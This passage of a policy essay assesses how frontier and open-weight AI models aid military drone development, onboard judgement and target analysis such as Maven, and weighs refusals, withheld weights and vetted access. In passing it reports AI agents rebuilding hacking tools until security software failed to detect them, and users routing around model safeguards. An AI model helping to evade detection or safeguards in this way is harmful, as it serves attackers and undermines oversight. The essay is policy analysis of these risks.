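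The best evidence of rapid adaptation comes from hacking. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security software detected the group's tools, and rebuilt the tools until they were no longer detected. Hackers can run such a test in minutes, whereas a drone developer has to collect new pictures and fly the drone, or rely on a simulation that may not match real conditions.

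Retraining a model to fix one fault can also cause another. Steckler describes this "seesaw effect" as common in self-driving cars. Cars trained on crash data learned to swerve so sharply that they crashed more often. A developer who updates a detector for snow therefore has to check that it still works on grass.

A model might also help an army understand the other side's drones. The same espionage group stole a software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the design, including its parts and suppliers. Open-weight models are only some months behind frontier models on cyber tasks, so a refusal probably wouldn't delay a group this skilled for long.

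### Judgement aboard the drone

Small detectors can't tell whether a soldier is surrendering or whether a tank has already burned out. A larger model might be able to, but it would have to run on the drone or on a server that the drone stays connected to.

A 2026 study by GovAI, an AI governance research institute, found a trade-off between capability and speed, with neither small nor large models matching a human pilot. Small, narrow models respond quickly but can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large general-purpose models can take context into account, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and haven't yet been shown to work reliably when conditions vary.

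More capable models also need chips that are heavier, cost more and use more power. GovAI therefore expects armies to run their best models on servers and on small numbers of large, expensive drones, and to run simpler models on cheap, mass-produced drones. It also expects armies to use less reliable systems where mistakes matter less, such as on unarmed flights or in areas without civilians or friendly troops.

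Servers are of limited use if the enemy can cut the link to them. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the American military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none.

GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's frontier models fit on most drones. The estimate assumes that drone hardware limits stay the same and that models keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate.

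At half a byte per parameter, the weights of the trillion-parameter model assumed earlier take up 500 GB. The memory needed for the same capability would have to halve six times, to 7.8 GB, to just fit into the 8 GB of a Jetson Orin Nano Super, with almost no room for anything else. That would take three years if it halved every six months, or one year if it halved every two months. A large drone with a 128 GB computer would need only two halvings. The starting size is a guess, so the timing could be quite different for a real model.

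The estimate covers only whether the model fits. To be useful in combat, the model would also have to answer fast enough and do the job well. Frontier models on servers will have improved by then, so the model on the drone would still be behind them.

Current tests suggest that getting a model to fly a drone well may be harder than fitting it on board. In *Project Pilot*, the models wrote the drone's software in advance instead of steering it themselves. The benchmark's developers explain in a forum discussion, *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, that when they let a model choose each movement, the drone was too slow to follow anyone, and the models were also "really bad" at steering. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models could navigate well but had trouble following the required procedure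 and ending the task properly. A search drone with this problem might reach the missing walker and then keep flying.

Steckler similarly reports that systems combining vision with language-based reasoning remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. The Russian freelancers' plan to put a small language model on each drone shows that some developers will try to use such systems anyway. The freelancers could use a free model because they seem to have been willing to accept poor judgement.

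Withholding weights matters more than refusals when the model making judgements has to run on board the drone. A drone maker can't install Claude without stolen weights or Anthropic's cooperation. If open-weight models continue to catch up with frontier models within months, and small models do so within a year or so after that, withholding weights will only delay this use.

### Analysis and target selection away from the drone

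Size is much less of a problem on a server, and here armies already use frontier models. The American military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, helps staff find and process targets. Work on Maven began in 2017, and for most of that time the system relied on computer vision. Steckler relays figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the American government:

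| Tools in use | Targets processed per day |
|---|---|
| Before computer vision | Fewer than 100 |
| Computer vision | 1,000 |
| Computer vision and Claude | 5,000 |

On these figures, the older technology brought at least a tenfold increase, and Claude brought a further fivefold increase. Claude's inclusion in Maven is well documented, but the evidence for the size of the effect is one official's account, and "processed" could mean anything from checking coordinates to recommending an attack.

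Accounts of Claude's role also differ. The official said Claude streamlined the operators' work, whereas the Washington Post reported that it identified and prioritised targets. A model that fills in forms and summarises reports has much less influence over who dies than one that ranks targets. Claude was also reportedly used in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but it is unclear how.

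Faster processing probably did not make the war in Iran more successful. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is far below 5,000, so something other than processing speed probably limited the number of strikes for most of the campaign. Steckler argues that American forces struggled to achieve their aims despite the scale of the bombing, and compares the number of targets with the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam.

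The speed also puts pressure on the people who approve attacks. Checking 5,000 targets a day at 10 minutes each would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. An army could assign that many people, but it could also cut the time spent on each target.

The Pentagon mostly replaced Claude with other hosted models, which aren't free. An army without access to those can run an open-weight model on its own servers. One of the people Anthropic banned, apparently a Chinese military researcher, had connected targeting software built with Claude to a separate model on an internal network, so the finished software didn't depend on Claude.

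Anthropic's tests suggest that open-weight models can do much of the analysis too. Kimi K3 was about as good as the best Claude model at linking simulated social media accounts belonging to the same person, except in the hardest cases. When models estimated where people lived from their posts, the typical error was 26 km for Kimi K3 and 20 km for the best Claude model. The gap was much larger when they estimated where a photograph was taken, with errors of 385 km for Kimi K3 and 37 km for the best Claude model. None of these tests involved finding something on a battlefield in near real time, so they are an imperfect guide to a system like Maven.

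### What the restrictions cost drone developers

The strongest evidence that refusals matter is GovAI's finding that safeguards make it harder for drone developers to use leading American models to write code for military autonomy. Because the weights are private, drone developers also can't fine-tune these models on military data. The AI companies put little effort into making their models run efficiently outside data centres, and they may not want copies in combat zones, where an enemy could steal them. Drone developers would lose nothing from these restrictions if free substitutes were just as good.

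CSIS found that Russian developers manage without American hosted models by adapting open-weight ones. Russia's national AI strategy, updated in 2024, acknowledges the country's limited access to advanced computers and aims to put models developed abroad to practical use. CSIS offers less evidence about how well the resulting applications work.

The two findings are compatible. Restrictions make a developer's work harder, and open-weight models reduce the difficulty without removing it. GovAI says that open weights solve many of the problems it found, but the best open models are Chinese. The American military has to choose between Chinese models, which might contain hidden vulnerabilities, and American ones, which may be weaker. Russia already uses both Western and Chinese models, so the restrictions may burden American contractors more than Russian ones, as Meta's licence did.

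Still, the Russian freelancers chose Claude. Some users of Chinese services may also have received Claude's answers without knowing it. Anthropic says DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, including requests from someone working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Using an open-weight model through its developer's website is therefore weaker evidence of independence from American companies than running a downloaded copy.

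### Vetted access

GovAI recommends that American developers consider giving vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer restrictions to build software for autonomous drones. It also suggests that developers make models for the military that need less computing power, and that they watch for adversaries of the United States using coding agents for drone work.

A classifier can't distinguish a film-maker from an arms company if both send the same request for tracking code, but a provider that has vetted its customers doesn't have to guess the purpose from the wording alone. Anthropic similarly now thinks trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer its models' strongest abilities in advanced biology.

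The main objection is that vetted access would speed up the development of autonomous weapons. GovAI accepts this concern as valid but wants developers to weigh it against the danger of American forces relying on less reliable or Chinese models. GovAI argues from the American side, but other countries could respond to better American drones by developing their own faster, which might leave the world as a whole no safer.

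Vetting a customer also does not check what later happens to the software. A firm that loses its access keeps the code it has written and may sell drones to armies the AI developer would never have approved.

Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on what armies would do without the help. If they would field these drones anyway, better software could mean fewer attacks on the wrong object. But some armies hold back because the software is unreliable. Ukraine doesn't let its long-range drones select their own targets over cities, and more reliable software would remove one reason for that rule. Steckler, who is also a researcher at GovAI, warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could make countries quicker to go to war.

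A developer could help vetted firms with testing and navigation while refusing to work on target selection. This restriction would be hard to enforce because a simple selection rule takes little code, which the firm could write itself.

### How far free substitutes cover each contribution

The table starts with the contribution that free substitutes cover best:

| Contribution | Main free substitute | What a frontier model still adds |
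|---|---|---|
| Labels and generated pictures | Open-vocabulary detectors, open-weight image generators, a few days of manual work | Very little for a small detector |
| Faster adaptation | Open-weight assistants and free training software | Probably hours per update, since filming and test flights take most of the time |
| Analysis away from the drone | Open-weight models on the user's own servers | Better results in hard cases |
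| Engineering labour | Free software, online guides and open-weight assistants | The largest measured advantage, in tests that left out free components |
| Judgement aboard the drone | Small open-weight vision-language models | Possibly a great deal, once a capable model is small and fast enough |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain. The comparison between analysis and engineering depends mainly on one company's tests of one open-weight model, and a new release could change it within months. Adaptation could also move down the table if an update needs difficult new software as well as new pictures.

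The contributions are also not ordered by the amount of harm. Free substitutes cover analysis fairly well, yet analysis is the only contribution on the list that has reportedly helped an army strike thousands of targets. Refusals can hinder engineering the most, because the user has to keep sending requests until the software works. They would matter much more to a small group without experienced programmers than to a state that can hire them.
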